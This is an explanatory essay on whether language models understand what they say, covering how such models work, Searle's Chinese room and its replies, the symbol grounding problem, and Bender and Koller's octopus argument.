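# Whether machines can understand what they say, and whether understanding arrives gradually or suddenly

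## What is being asked, and the terms the answers use

The debate over machine understanding is about whether a computer that uses language can grasp what its words mean, or only arranges words that mean something to people. René Descartes raised an early form of the doubt in the seventeenth century, when he argued that a machine might utter words but could never give a fitting answer to whatever anyone said to it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, compare that claim with the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which converse on almost any topic. Fluent conversation has not ended the argument. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, report a survey of 480 language-processing researchers, of whom 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial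 sense, and 49% disagreed. A separate dispute is whether understanding builds up by degrees or arrives all at once.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) includes a useful test case. A user wants to get a car washed, says the car wash is 50 metres from home, and asks whether to drive or walk. Two models, Gemini and DeepSeek, both recommended walking, overlooking that the car has to be at the car wash. One reply ended with an offer to help organise the rest of the day, and the other called the question trickier than it sounds.

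Answering "drive" doesn't seem enough to show that a model understood the question, since a program that always printed "drive" would pass. A model that answers "walk" may still understand English. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a company's own informal trial, only 71.5% of 10,000 people chose "drive" over "walk". Wu and colleagues also found that models which had gone along with flawed requests of this kind could often supply the missing fact once the researchers removed the original framing.

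A better test is to vary the distance and see how the answer changes. Anyone who understands that the car has to be at the car wash will say "drive" at 20 metres and at two kilometres. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) varied the distance for seven models, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require the car. In every model, the preference for walking changed with distance in much the same way for both trips. The car wash shifted the preference towards driving by roughly the same amount at each distance. The errand therefore influenced the output, but much less than it should have. Whether this counts as a little understanding or none depends on how "understanding" is defined.

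### Three things called understanding

One kind of understanding is knowing what a sentence means. A traveller can understand "the last train leaves at six" without believing it. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning or understanding comes first. Rumfitt (1998), in *Meaning and understanding*, describes an influential school for which a theory of meaning simply is a theory of understanding. Its rivals explain meaning through something else, such as truth or inference, and then treat understanding as correctly recovering that meaning.

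Sometimes understanding means grasping how the parts of a subject connect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts this with knowledge, which can come in isolated pieces. I can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. To understand why my coffee spilled, I have to connect the spill with the knee that jostled the table. Philosophers call the understanding of a whole body of information "objectual understanding"; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives "understanding politics" as an example. A person can follow every sentence in a guide to income tax and still not understand income tax. The car-wash replies look like a lapse of this kind, because the models had the relevant facts about cars and car washes available but did not connect them.

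People also sometimes use "understanding" to mean an experience, the feeling of suddenly getting a proof or a joke. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, argued that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Conspiracy theorists, for example, often have the feeling about explanations that are false. Other kinds of experience may matter more to what a word means. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of "tickle", which people connect with a sensation that no language model has had.

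Whether a machine counts as understanding can therefore depend on which sense of the word is meant. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) says that current models have substantial functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but lack the embodied, experiential kind. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a framework on which the same machine may understand according to some accounts but not others. The dispute is still about more than word choice. People who say a system understands usually mean that it grasps the meaning of words or a subject matter, rather than just producing correct outputs by some means, but they disagree about what grasping requires.

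### Aboutness, form and reference

Much of that disagreement uses the vocabulary of *intentionality*, the property of being about something, which has no special connection to intending. A thought about Manhattan has intentionality, and so does a desire for chocolate. The thing thought about need not exist, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also includes thoughts about Harry Potter.

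The word "eggs" on a shopping list is about eggs only because people write and read it that way, and philosophers call this *derived* intentionality. The shopper's wish for eggs seems to be about eggs whether or not anybody interprets it, which would make its intentionality *original*. John Searle, the American philosopher who used his "Chinese room" thought experiment to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding, held that computers have only the derived kind. Daniel Dennett rejected the distinction. He held that all intentionality is derived, even our own, because attributing beliefs and desires is a way to predict behaviour rather than a description of some inner property. Others hold that one thing is about another because of a causal connection between them. A photograph of Alan Turing, for example, is of Turing even if everyone who sees it takes him for somebody else.

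The word "car" in a chatbot's reply has derived intentionality because the user reads it as being about cars. It is an open question whether anything in the model is about cars without a user interpreting it that way.

*Syntax* is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and *semantics* is what they mean. Someone who reads no Finnish can correctly alphabetize a box of Finnish index cards, because she can sort by the shapes of the letters without knowing what the words mean. A sentence can also be grammatical and still be nonsense, like Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously."

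*Reference*, finally, is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for. "The capital of Germany" and "the largest city in Germany" both refer to Berlin, although they differ in meaning. "Perpetual motion machine" has a meaning but refers to nothing. Explaining how a machine's words could refer to things would therefore only partly explain how they could mean anything.

### How a language model works

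A language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations, arranged in layers, whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights, example by example, to reduce the network's errors, and nobody writes the rules by which the network handles language.

The process begins by cutting text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix the vocabulary of tokens before training starts, and *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) puts its typical size at around 100,000. Each token is numbered by its place in the vocabulary, so the number for "Berlin" doesn't describe the city.

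The network then replaces each token's number with a *vector*, a list of many numbers that training can adjust. At first, the vector for "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. A mechanism called *attention* then adds information from the context. For each token, the network calculates how relevant other tokens in the passage are and mixes information from them into the token's vector in proportion to their relevance. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information from "class" to the vector for "it". Each layer runs many such calculations in parallel, and the next layer repeats the process on the results.

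The network uses the final vectors to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, written P(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁), the chance that xₖ comes next given everything before it. After "The capital of Germany is", a well-trained model gives "Berlin" a high probability. During training, the network receives a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. To write text, the system picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens at each step gives the probability of the whole passage.

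Developers call this stage *pretraining*, and it can take in trillions of words. It produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions. Further training on sample questions and good answers teaches the model to respond as an assistant. Developers then use rewards, often based on people's rankings of rival answers, to make some kinds of response more likely. Lin stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than just adding a filter on top.

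Many current products use networks trained on images and other media as well as text. Software around the network can treat part of its output as a command, such as a web search or a database query, run it, and feed the result back as new input. A series of predictions can thus direct a series of actions. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the system, so apparent learning in a conversation comes from the text in the model's input, including any notes that the product stores elsewhere and inserts later.

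### Why "it only predicts the next word" settles little

Millière and Buckner use the term *redescription fallacy* for the argument that a model built to predict tokens does only that, and so cannot reason or understand. The conclusion does not follow, because later training optimises the network for something other than prediction, and because the objective that shaped a system does not completely describe what the system does.

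Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue the point about later training by comparing two products. Play-Doh began as wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children played with it and its maker started to adapt it for play. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but there is little sign that its maker has reworked the formula for that purpose, so on this account it remains a water displacer. Language models resemble Play-Doh because developers have reworked them to answer questions and give advice. This seems right about what the models are for, but it doesn't apply to base models, which haven't had the later training. It also concerns function, which a thing can have without understanding anything.

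They also make a broader argument. Suppose one model is good on baseball and bad on baking, and another is the opposite. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain the difference. Explaining it requires knowing what each network has learned. There is also no obvious reason to stop reducing at tokens. By the same reasoning, a model is "just" doing arithmetic, which few people find an informative account of what it does. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, whom they quote as an opponent, calls next-token prediction an engineering fact about these systems. He also says that it is enough to solve reasoning problems a model has not seen before, so it seems a stretch to say that models "just" predict tokens.

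*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that if some procedure can tell a model's run of *k* tokens from a genuine run, then the model's next-token penalty is not yet as low as it could be. Reducing the error on single tokens therefore also pushes the model towards longer passages that are hard to tell from genuine text.

None of this shows that a model understands. Grzankowski and colleagues expressly leave open whether models are sensitive to meaning. The training objective still counts as evidence, since Millière and Buckner accept that training data and objectives plausibly limit what a network can learn. But finding out what it did learn requires examining the trained network.

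### Degrees and speed

"Is understanding gradual or sudden?" combines two questions, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is whether understanding comes in degrees, as height does, or is all-or-nothing, like being a winning lottery ticket. The second is how quickly a system comes to understand.

A graded property can arrive gradually, as a child's height does, or it can jump. A reader halfway through a detective novel may follow the plot poorly, learn that the narrator has been lying, and follow it far better a minute later. An all-or-nothing property can take a moment or years to arrive. A room becomes lit at the flick of a switch, but a bridge may take five years to become crossable, because nobody can drive over it until the last section is in place. An inspector who weighed the steel would record steady progress, while one who counted the cars would record none for five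 years and then a sudden increase.

So whether a model's test scores rise suddenly or smoothly does not establish whether understanding is all-or-nothing or graded. The feeling of insight is no better a guide, if de Regt is right that people can have either the feeling or the understanding without the other.

Ordinary speech blurs the matter further by putting cut-offs on graded properties. *Explicating objectual understanding* treats understanding a subject as a matter of degree. Understanding increases with how well a person can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts and how well justified the person's commitment to it is. The paper still allows a threshold above which we simply say that someone understands, just as we call some people "tall" even though height varies continuously. Searle granted that understanding has degrees, giving his own weak German as an example, but insisted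 that a computer's share "is zero", which is consistent with a graded scale.

Understanding may also come in several kinds. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes three tiers: forming concepts, keeping track of facts about the world, and finding a compact principle that replaces memorised facts. A system might reach one tier gradually and another suddenly.

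For language models, "sudden" is ambiguous in another way. Researchers can follow a single network through training and look for an abrupt change, such as grokking, a late switch from memorised answers to a general solution. They can also compare finished networks of different sizes and look for emergent abilities, which the larger networks show and the smaller ones lack. Each point on the graph is then a separate network, so a jump between points doesn't mean that any one network changed suddenly. A large model might learn long division steadily over weeks of training and still appear on the graph as the first model that can do it.

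## Searle's argument that running a program is not enough

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) used his Chinese room thought experiment to argue that a computer has no understanding at all. His target was what he called *strong AI*, the view that a computer running the right program literally understands and that the program also explains how people understand. He did not object to *weak AI*, which treats computers only as useful tools for studying the mind.

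Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When people are asked whether he ate the hamburger, they say no, even though the story leaves that out. Schank's program could print the same answer because its designers had given it a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants, to fill the gap.

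### The room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside send in a second batch, along with rules in English for matching it to the first. They then send in a third batch, with more rules that tell him which Chinese characters to pass back out. He can follow the rules just by looking at the shapes of the characters. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the characters he returns "answers" and the English rules "the program".

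They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. Eventually the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody could tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. But he has no idea what the Chinese stories are about, while he knows that the English ones are about hamburgers. He has everything the program could give a computer, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that Schank's computer doesn't understand its stories either, in Chinese or in English.

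The English half of Searle's thought experiment provides a comparison. The man answers equally well in Chinese and English but understands only English. Searle infers that the man's understanding of English can't consist of good answers and a program for producing them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea back to Gottfried Leibniz, who imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing against one another but nothing that explained a perception. In "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, who wrote as A. Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. They learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Leibniz's visitor only watches the machinery, and each of Dneprov's students does only a small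 part of the work. Searle does all of it himself, so he can say from his own experience whether it gives him any understanding.

### Two versions of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument as a *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a view by deriving something false from it:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
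2. I could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. To establish the second premise, Searle has to show that no program would make him understand Chinese, because defenders of strong AI need only one program that works. He thinks he has shown this, because a person could follow any set of formal rules without knowing what the symbols mean.

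Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, put the argument more generally, as three "axioms" and a conclusion:

- Axiom 1: Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
- Axiom 2: Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
- Axiom 3: Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.
- Conclusion: Programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor guarantee them.

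The first axiom means that the same program can run on very different hardware, and that its symbols can stand for anything the user likes. The second is that thoughts are about things. Searle uses the Chinese room to support the third.

Searle has another argument for the third axiom. Suppose he gets bored in the room and decides to treat the characters as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking through the window decides that they are stock-market predictions. He argues that nothing in the shuffling makes one reading correct, so the characters have no meaning of their own. Relabeling a few characters this way is easy, but it would be far harder to find a reading on which a long Chinese conversation is also a sensible game of chess. Searle doesn't show how to do this, because he takes it as obvious that formal symbols put no limit on how people can interpret them.

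The reductio depends on what happens to one man, while the axioms are about syntax and semantics in general, so a good reply to one version of the argument may not answer the other.

### Who is supposed to understand Chinese?

People who make the *systems reply* agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they hold that the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. If they are right, the second premise of the reductio is about the wrong thing, because the man alone doesn't run the program. He is more like a computer's processor.

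Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the calculations in his head. He could even leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so the system wouldn't either.

That last step doesn't follow as it stands, because part of a person can do things that the person can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the philosopher Jack Copeland: modules in our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, although few of us could solve one ourselves. Similarly, something inside the man who memorised the rulebook might understand Chinese without his knowing it.

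Searle anticipated this reply. He says the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too. The stomach is a poor comparison because it can't hold a conversation. His description of the Chinese part also assumes what he needs to prove. That part reliably gives the right answers about hamburgers, and the dispute is over whether doing so could ever amount to knowing what the word means.

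Searle makes the same complaint about his opponents, who he thinks simply insist that the system understands. He is right that the systems reply gives no positive reason to believe that it does. But he claims to have refuted strong AI, which requires showing that the system doesn't understand, so a critic only needs to point out that he hasn't shown this.

The *virtual mind reply* is aimed at the first premise instead. Its defenders say strong AI requires only that running the program creates understanding, even if that understanding belongs to something other than what runs the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a video-game console running two characters, a smart one who understands Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English. The console can't be both smart and stupid, so these traits must belong to the characters.

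The philosopher David Cole developed the reply by considering specific conversations. Suppose someone outside the room asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't give Searle's height or describe his breakfast, and his memories and beliefs play no part in producing them. Cole then imagines a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in each language express a different set of memories and include a denial of knowing the other language. If there are two minds, they can't both be the operator's, and neither seems to be his, since neither has his memories. His ignorance of Chinese would then be no evidence that nobody in the room understands it.

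Searle's remarks about subsystems suggest he would respond that a second mind made of symbol-shuffling would have no more access to the meanings than he has. The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks Searle never adequately answered the objection. The physicist Roger Penrose, who sides with Searle, finds it implausible that carrying out the steps could produce a disembodied understanding that doesn't affect the consciousness of the person carrying them out. But if Cole is right, we should not expect that person to notice the understanding.

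Cole's argument doesn't settle whether there is any understanding in the room, only whose it would be if there were. People call a video game character smart without thinking that anything in the console is smart, and the Chinese speaker in the room might be only that kind of character.

### Robots, simulated brains and other people

People who make the *robot reply* accept that a computer shut in a room can't understand language. They propose giving it a body with a camera and arms, so that its word for hamburgers has some connection to hamburgers. Searle points out that this concedes that running a program isn't enough. But they reject the broader suggestion that no computer could understand.

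Searle answers by putting himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but as far as he can tell, he just has more characters to match. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who helped develop the theory that the mind is a kind of computer, replied that a man following rules is the wrong kind of link between the symbols and the world. It doesn't follow that every link is the wrong kind, although Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was.

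Fodor later attacked the second premise by denying that the man runs the program. In a real computer, he said, each symbol directly causes what comes next, without a person in between. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received. Fodor's denial does seem odd. In the 1940s the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote a chess program for a person to carry out by hand, and we would naturally say that the person runs it.

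In the *brain simulator reply*, the program reproduces every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the stories. This gives the first premise a specific program that is hard to dismiss, because a defender can ask why the speaker understands Chinese if the simulation doesn't.

Searle calls this a strange suggestion for a believer in strong AI, which was supposed to let us explain the mind without studying the brain. He replaces the symbols with a huge set of water pipes. The man looks up which valves to turn, each connection stands in for a synapse, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand anything, because the pipes reproduce the pattern of neuron firings but lack the brain's power to produce understanding.

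In the original room, the argument relied on Searle knowing that he didn't understand Chinese. With the pipes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he is only helping the machinery work, and the argument relies instead on our sense that plumbing doesn't understand. Neurons don't seem likely to understand anything either. Cole imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious, and suggests that they would find it implausible that together they understood English.

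Another thought experiment replaces the neurons gradually. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, which follows one by Zenon Pylyshyn, a patient called Otto has a disease that disables his neurons one after another. Surgeons replace each with an artificial neuron that sends the same signals, and Searle controls the replacements by radio from his room. Otto's behaviour never changes, and he still says that he understands English. If Searle is right about simulated brains, Otto loses his understanding somewhere along the way without any change in what he says or does. Searle can accept this without contradicting himself, but then a person's own report of whether he understands is no longer reliable, and the Chinese room argument depends on such a report.

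Searle agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would reasonably take it to understand, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thought we would stop once we learned that it was only following a program. Defenders of the *other minds reply* see no reason to stop. We know only from their behaviour that other people understand, so they argue that the same behaviour should count for a computer as well. If it does count, there is reason to doubt the second premise, because the Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's.

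Searle answered that the issue is what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He said it can't just be computation and output, because those can exist without understanding. This reply is only as strong as the original argument, since anyone who thinks the whole room understands will deny that the room is an example of computation and output without understanding.

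Critics also object that if a creature could behave exactly as though it understood without understanding, natural selection couldn't have favoured understanding, because neither predators nor mates could tell the difference. Searle could reply that evolution favoured brains that produce the behaviour by producing understanding, even if some other device could produce it without understanding. Similarly, wings evolved because they let birds fly, although balloons fly without them.

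### Causal powers and the luminous room

Searle argues that brains have a causal power that programs lack. In his view, usually called *biological naturalism*, understanding is a biological phenomenon that brains cause, much as stomachs cause digestion. For example, he says that a peptide called angiotensin II causes certain neurons in the hypothalamus to fire, and their firing causes at least some kinds of thirst. He adds a fourth axiom, "Brains cause minds", and infers that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equivalent to a brain's.

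Searle allowed that something other than living tissue, such as silicon or whatever a Martian's brain consists of, might have the powers needed for a mind. Similarly, an electric engine can drive a car as fast as a petrol engine if it produces as much power. He denied only that a program could supply the powers needed for a mind. The same program could run on water pipes, or on a computer made from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, and he thought it obvious that these don't understand anything.

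Searle also argued that people confuse simulating a thing with producing it. A computer simulation of a fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood, and a simulation of digestion doesn't digest a pizza, so he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. For some activities, though, a good enough simulation seems to be the real thing. A calculator that imitates human addition still gets the sum, and a program that imitates a chess player can still beat you at chess. Searle would reply that the calculator doesn't understand that "4" means four. But his opponents think that understanding is more like adding than like digesting, so the fire and pizza examples don't settle the dispute.

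In *Could a Machine Think?*, the philosophers Churchland and Churchland (1990) ask which of the brain's causal powers an artificial mind would need. It surely wouldn't need the power to smell bad when rotting. They describe an artificial retina that Carver Mead and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology built from electronic circuits. It contains no neurochemicals, but it responds to real light and its output is very like that of a natural retina. Searle could accept the example, since the retina is a physical device rather than just a program. But he requires "equivalent" powers without specifying which features of the brain to copy, and finding out would take research.

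Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. Their objection is to the third axiom, which they think carries about 90% of the weight of the conclusion. A believer in strong AI has no reason to grant it. To show that an intuition about a room can't establish such a claim, they imagine a critic of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic argues as follows:

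- Electricity and magnetism are forces.
- The essential property of light is luminance.
- Forces by themselves neither amount to luminance nor guarantee it.
- So electricity and magnetism neither amount to light nor guarantee it.

To support the third step, the critic describes a man waving a magnet in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, the waving produces electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays pitch-black.

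The critic is wrong, because the magnet does produce waves of the same kind as light. The man moves it too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, for anyone to see them. The critic judged the theory by how the room looked, and Churchland and Churchland think Searle makes the same mistake about meaning. On their view, only further research could show whether manipulating symbols can produce meaning.

Searle replies that the two cases differ. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects that physicists can investigate. The symbols 0 and 1 have no physical powers except to bring about the next step of the program, so there is nothing more to discover about them. The computer's hardware does have physical powers, but according to strong AI the hardware doesn't matter.

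This leaves out a third possibility, that having a mind depends on the pattern in which physical states cause one another. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, hold this view. A running program organises the hardware's states into such a pattern, which is more than an abstract string of symbols and can exist in many different materials. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, similarly argued that programs have some minimal meaning because they make machines do things. Searle would say that the water pipes have the right pattern and still don't understand. But this relies on another intuition about how a strange system looks, and the luminous room was meant to show that such intuitions are poor evidence.

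### Networks that nobody wrote

In 1990, Churchland and Churchland argued that even if the Chinese room argument worked against ordinary programs, it would not apply to neural networks, because they transform patterns of activity instead of applying rules to symbols. Searle answered by imagining a "Chinese gym" full of English speakers who do the work of the network's nodes and connections, though none of them knows Chinese. Churchland and Churchland replied that no single neuron understands English either. They also calculated that copying a human brain this way would take at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths.

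Searle's better reply was that a machine working one step at a time can compute anything a parallel network can, so one man with enough time could do the work of the whole gym. Searle says that if the man wouldn't understand Chinese by doing the computations, neither would the network.

Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that the Chinese room is convincing because of a picture of AI in which a designer fixes the rules in advance and the symbols have no relations beyond those written down. Nothing inside the system responds to the kind of subject it is handling, so the man in the room treats questions about emotions and geography the same way. Kim thinks this was a fair picture of AI in 1980 but doesn't fit a trained network, in which words come to have systematic relations that no designer specified. Kim also cites an experiment in which researchers altered models' internal activity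 and asked them to report on the change. The most capable model succeeded only about 20% of the time, even with the best settings.

Kim claims only that Searle's conclusion needs fresh support now that the picture has changed, not that it is false. But parts of the old picture still fit. A language model's weights are much like a printed rulebook, since they normally stay fixed in use. The rules Searle had in mind also connected symbols with one another. Schank's scripts, for example, connected hamburgers with ordering, eating and paying. A rulebook that let someone pass for a native speaker would need a great many such connections. The clearest difference is that people wrote the rulebook's connections, while training produced the model's, and it isn't obvious why that should affect whether the man who follows them understands.

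Searle can also adapt the room to a modern language model. The man would have a trained network's weights, printed in books, and instructions for the arithmetic that produces the next token. A network with seven billion weights needs roughly 14 billion multiplications and additions per token. At one a second, without sleep, he would take more than 400 years to produce a single token. Speed isn't supposed to matter, because thinking slowly is still thinking, and at the end he would know no more Chinese than when he started. If the network represents Paris as close to Versailles, that fact is somewhere in his figures, but he can't recognise it. He would work out any report on the network's internal activity by the same arithmetic, and wouldn't understand that either.

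So Kim's argument doesn't get around the second premise, but it does help the systems reply. If the man follows a short list of rules for answering questions about restaurants, it is hard to see what else in the room could understand the stories. But if he spends centuries multiplying numbers he can't interpret, his own understanding seems much less relevant to what the whole system can do. The network's learned structure also gives the reply's defenders something specific to point to, though they would still have to explain why having that structure amounts to understanding.

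### From the program to the computer

The Chinese room gives good reason to think that carrying out a program doesn't, by itself, make whoever carries it out understand. To conclude that running the program creates no understanding at all, Searle also has to assume that nothing else in the room understands, neither the whole system nor a second mind. He supports this assumption mostly by calling the alternative absurd. His axioms avoid the question of who is in the room, but the third axiom then needs support from something other than the room.

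Applying the argument to an actual computer takes a further assumption. Searle says he hasn't tried to prove that a computer can't think. He concludes that running a program doesn't guarantee a mind, but a computer could still have a mind because of something else about it, just as bats can fly even though being a mammal doesn't guarantee flight. So when Searle says that Schank's computer understands nothing, he is also assuming that it has nothing besides its program that could give it understanding.

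That was plausible for a machine that answered a few questions about restaurants, but it is less clear for a language model. Its training text includes what people wrote about real restaurants and hamburgers, and training adjusted its weights to fit that text. If this history can connect the word "hamburger" to hamburgers, then the model has something that its program alone lacks, and Searle's axioms don't rule out that it understands the word.

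## The argument that text alone cannot supply meaning

Searle argued that no program could produce understanding by itself. Another objection to language models does not depend on whether he was right. Its defenders accept that a machine might come to understand language, but deny that it could do so by training on text alone. Text contains only words, they say, and a learner also needs some access to what the words are about. On this view, a model could process every restaurant review ever written without anything in it being about hamburgers. A different kind of training might solve the problem, since it would lie in the training rather than in the computer.

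### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The objection goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, whose *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who interpret it. He compared such a system to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every word she looks up leads only to more Chinese words. Harnad granted that codebreakers and scholars of dead languages manage something similar, but they already speak a language and know the world, so they can guess what a text is about. Someone learning Chinese as a first language from the dictionary would have no such knowledge to draw on.

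Harnad thought a machine could learn what words mean by connecting them to what it senses. It would first need representations that resemble what its senses take in, and then others that keep only the features that distinguish, say, horses from other animals. Once it could recognise horses and stripes and name them, it could learn some new words from words alone. For example, if it were told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

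Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that Harnad was criticising only systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and that he hoped neural networks would supply the missing connection to the senses. A language model is a neural network, but one trained only on text still seems able to connect words only to other words.

The learner doesn't need to perceive everything it talks about. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), a paper from Harnad's group, treats a dictionary as a network of words that define other words and examines how many a reader must already know to work out the rest. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues put the smallest sufficient set at about 1% of the dictionary. If Harnad is right, a model trained only on text lacks even that 1%. But its text contains far more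 than definitions, including recipes, quarrels, travel directions and accident reports, which people wrote in response to what was happening around them. The dictionary example doesn't show how much a learner could recover from those.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the objection to language models. ("NLU" is natural language understanding.) They define *form* as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

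M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, which are what speakers use expressions to convey. Each pair (e, i) in M links an expression to an intent it can convey. If I say "Could you open the window?", my intent concerns an actual window, and you understand me by working out that intent from my words and the situation. Bender and Koller also recognise a conventional meaning, which stays the same across an expression's uses and helps the listener work out the intent. A language model's training data contain expressions but not the intents behind them or the objects those intents concern. Bender and Koller conclude that the model therefore cannot learn how expressions relate to intents.

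"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates this argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. It notices that some words appear in similar contexts, though it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

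The octopus handles small talk well. One day A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it, and asks how it worked and how to improve it. The octopus can't build one and doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It can only draw on B's replies to similar messages, so it answers, "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say this is because she alone gives the reply its meaning. Later an angry bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus can't help, because a useful answer depends on what bears and sticks are like.

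The slogan for this view, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper mainly about the costs and risks of ever-larger models. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* that a stochastic parrot joins pieces of language according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. The word "parrot" suggests repetition, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Because the slogan allows for new combinations, showing that a model's text is original or copied won't decide whether the slogan is true.

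### When the octopus gives good advice

The octopus story contains a prediction that a system with access only to form will fail when someone brings it a new practical problem. It also contains a philosophical claim that the system wouldn't understand even if it succeeded.

The prediction now looks wrong. A current chatbot given the bear message will typically tell A not to run, to make herself look large and to keep the sticks between herself and the bear. It can also criticise the design of a catapult. Many current chatbots have also trained on images, but they don't seem to need them to give this advice. The octopus had heard two people chatting, whereas a language model has trained on writing by people who build things and people who have met bears. Bender and Koller seem to have underestimated how much one can work out about the world from text.

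They could still say that A supplies all the meaning when she reads the advice. This was convincing for "Cool idea, great job!", which fits almost any message. It is less convincing when the octopus says the rope is too short and it really is. Even if A interprets the sentence, she doesn't make it correct. The octopus must somehow keep track of how ropes and catapults behave, or at least of how sentences about them fit together. To say that this still isn't meaning is to return to the philosophical claim, which the octopus's failures can no longer support.

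People who lack a sense raise a different difficulty, because they learn words for things they have never perceived. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Landau and Gleitman studied a blind child called Kelli. When told to look up, she kept her head still and reached upwards, while sighted children in blindfolds tilted their faces. For her, "look" meant exploring with her hands. Blind adults also know a good deal about colour. In *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), Judy Kim and colleagues found that blind people agreed less than sighted people about the colours of particular objects. But both groups drew similar conclusions about when colour would be consistent, expecting two examples of the same natural kind to match more often than two cars.

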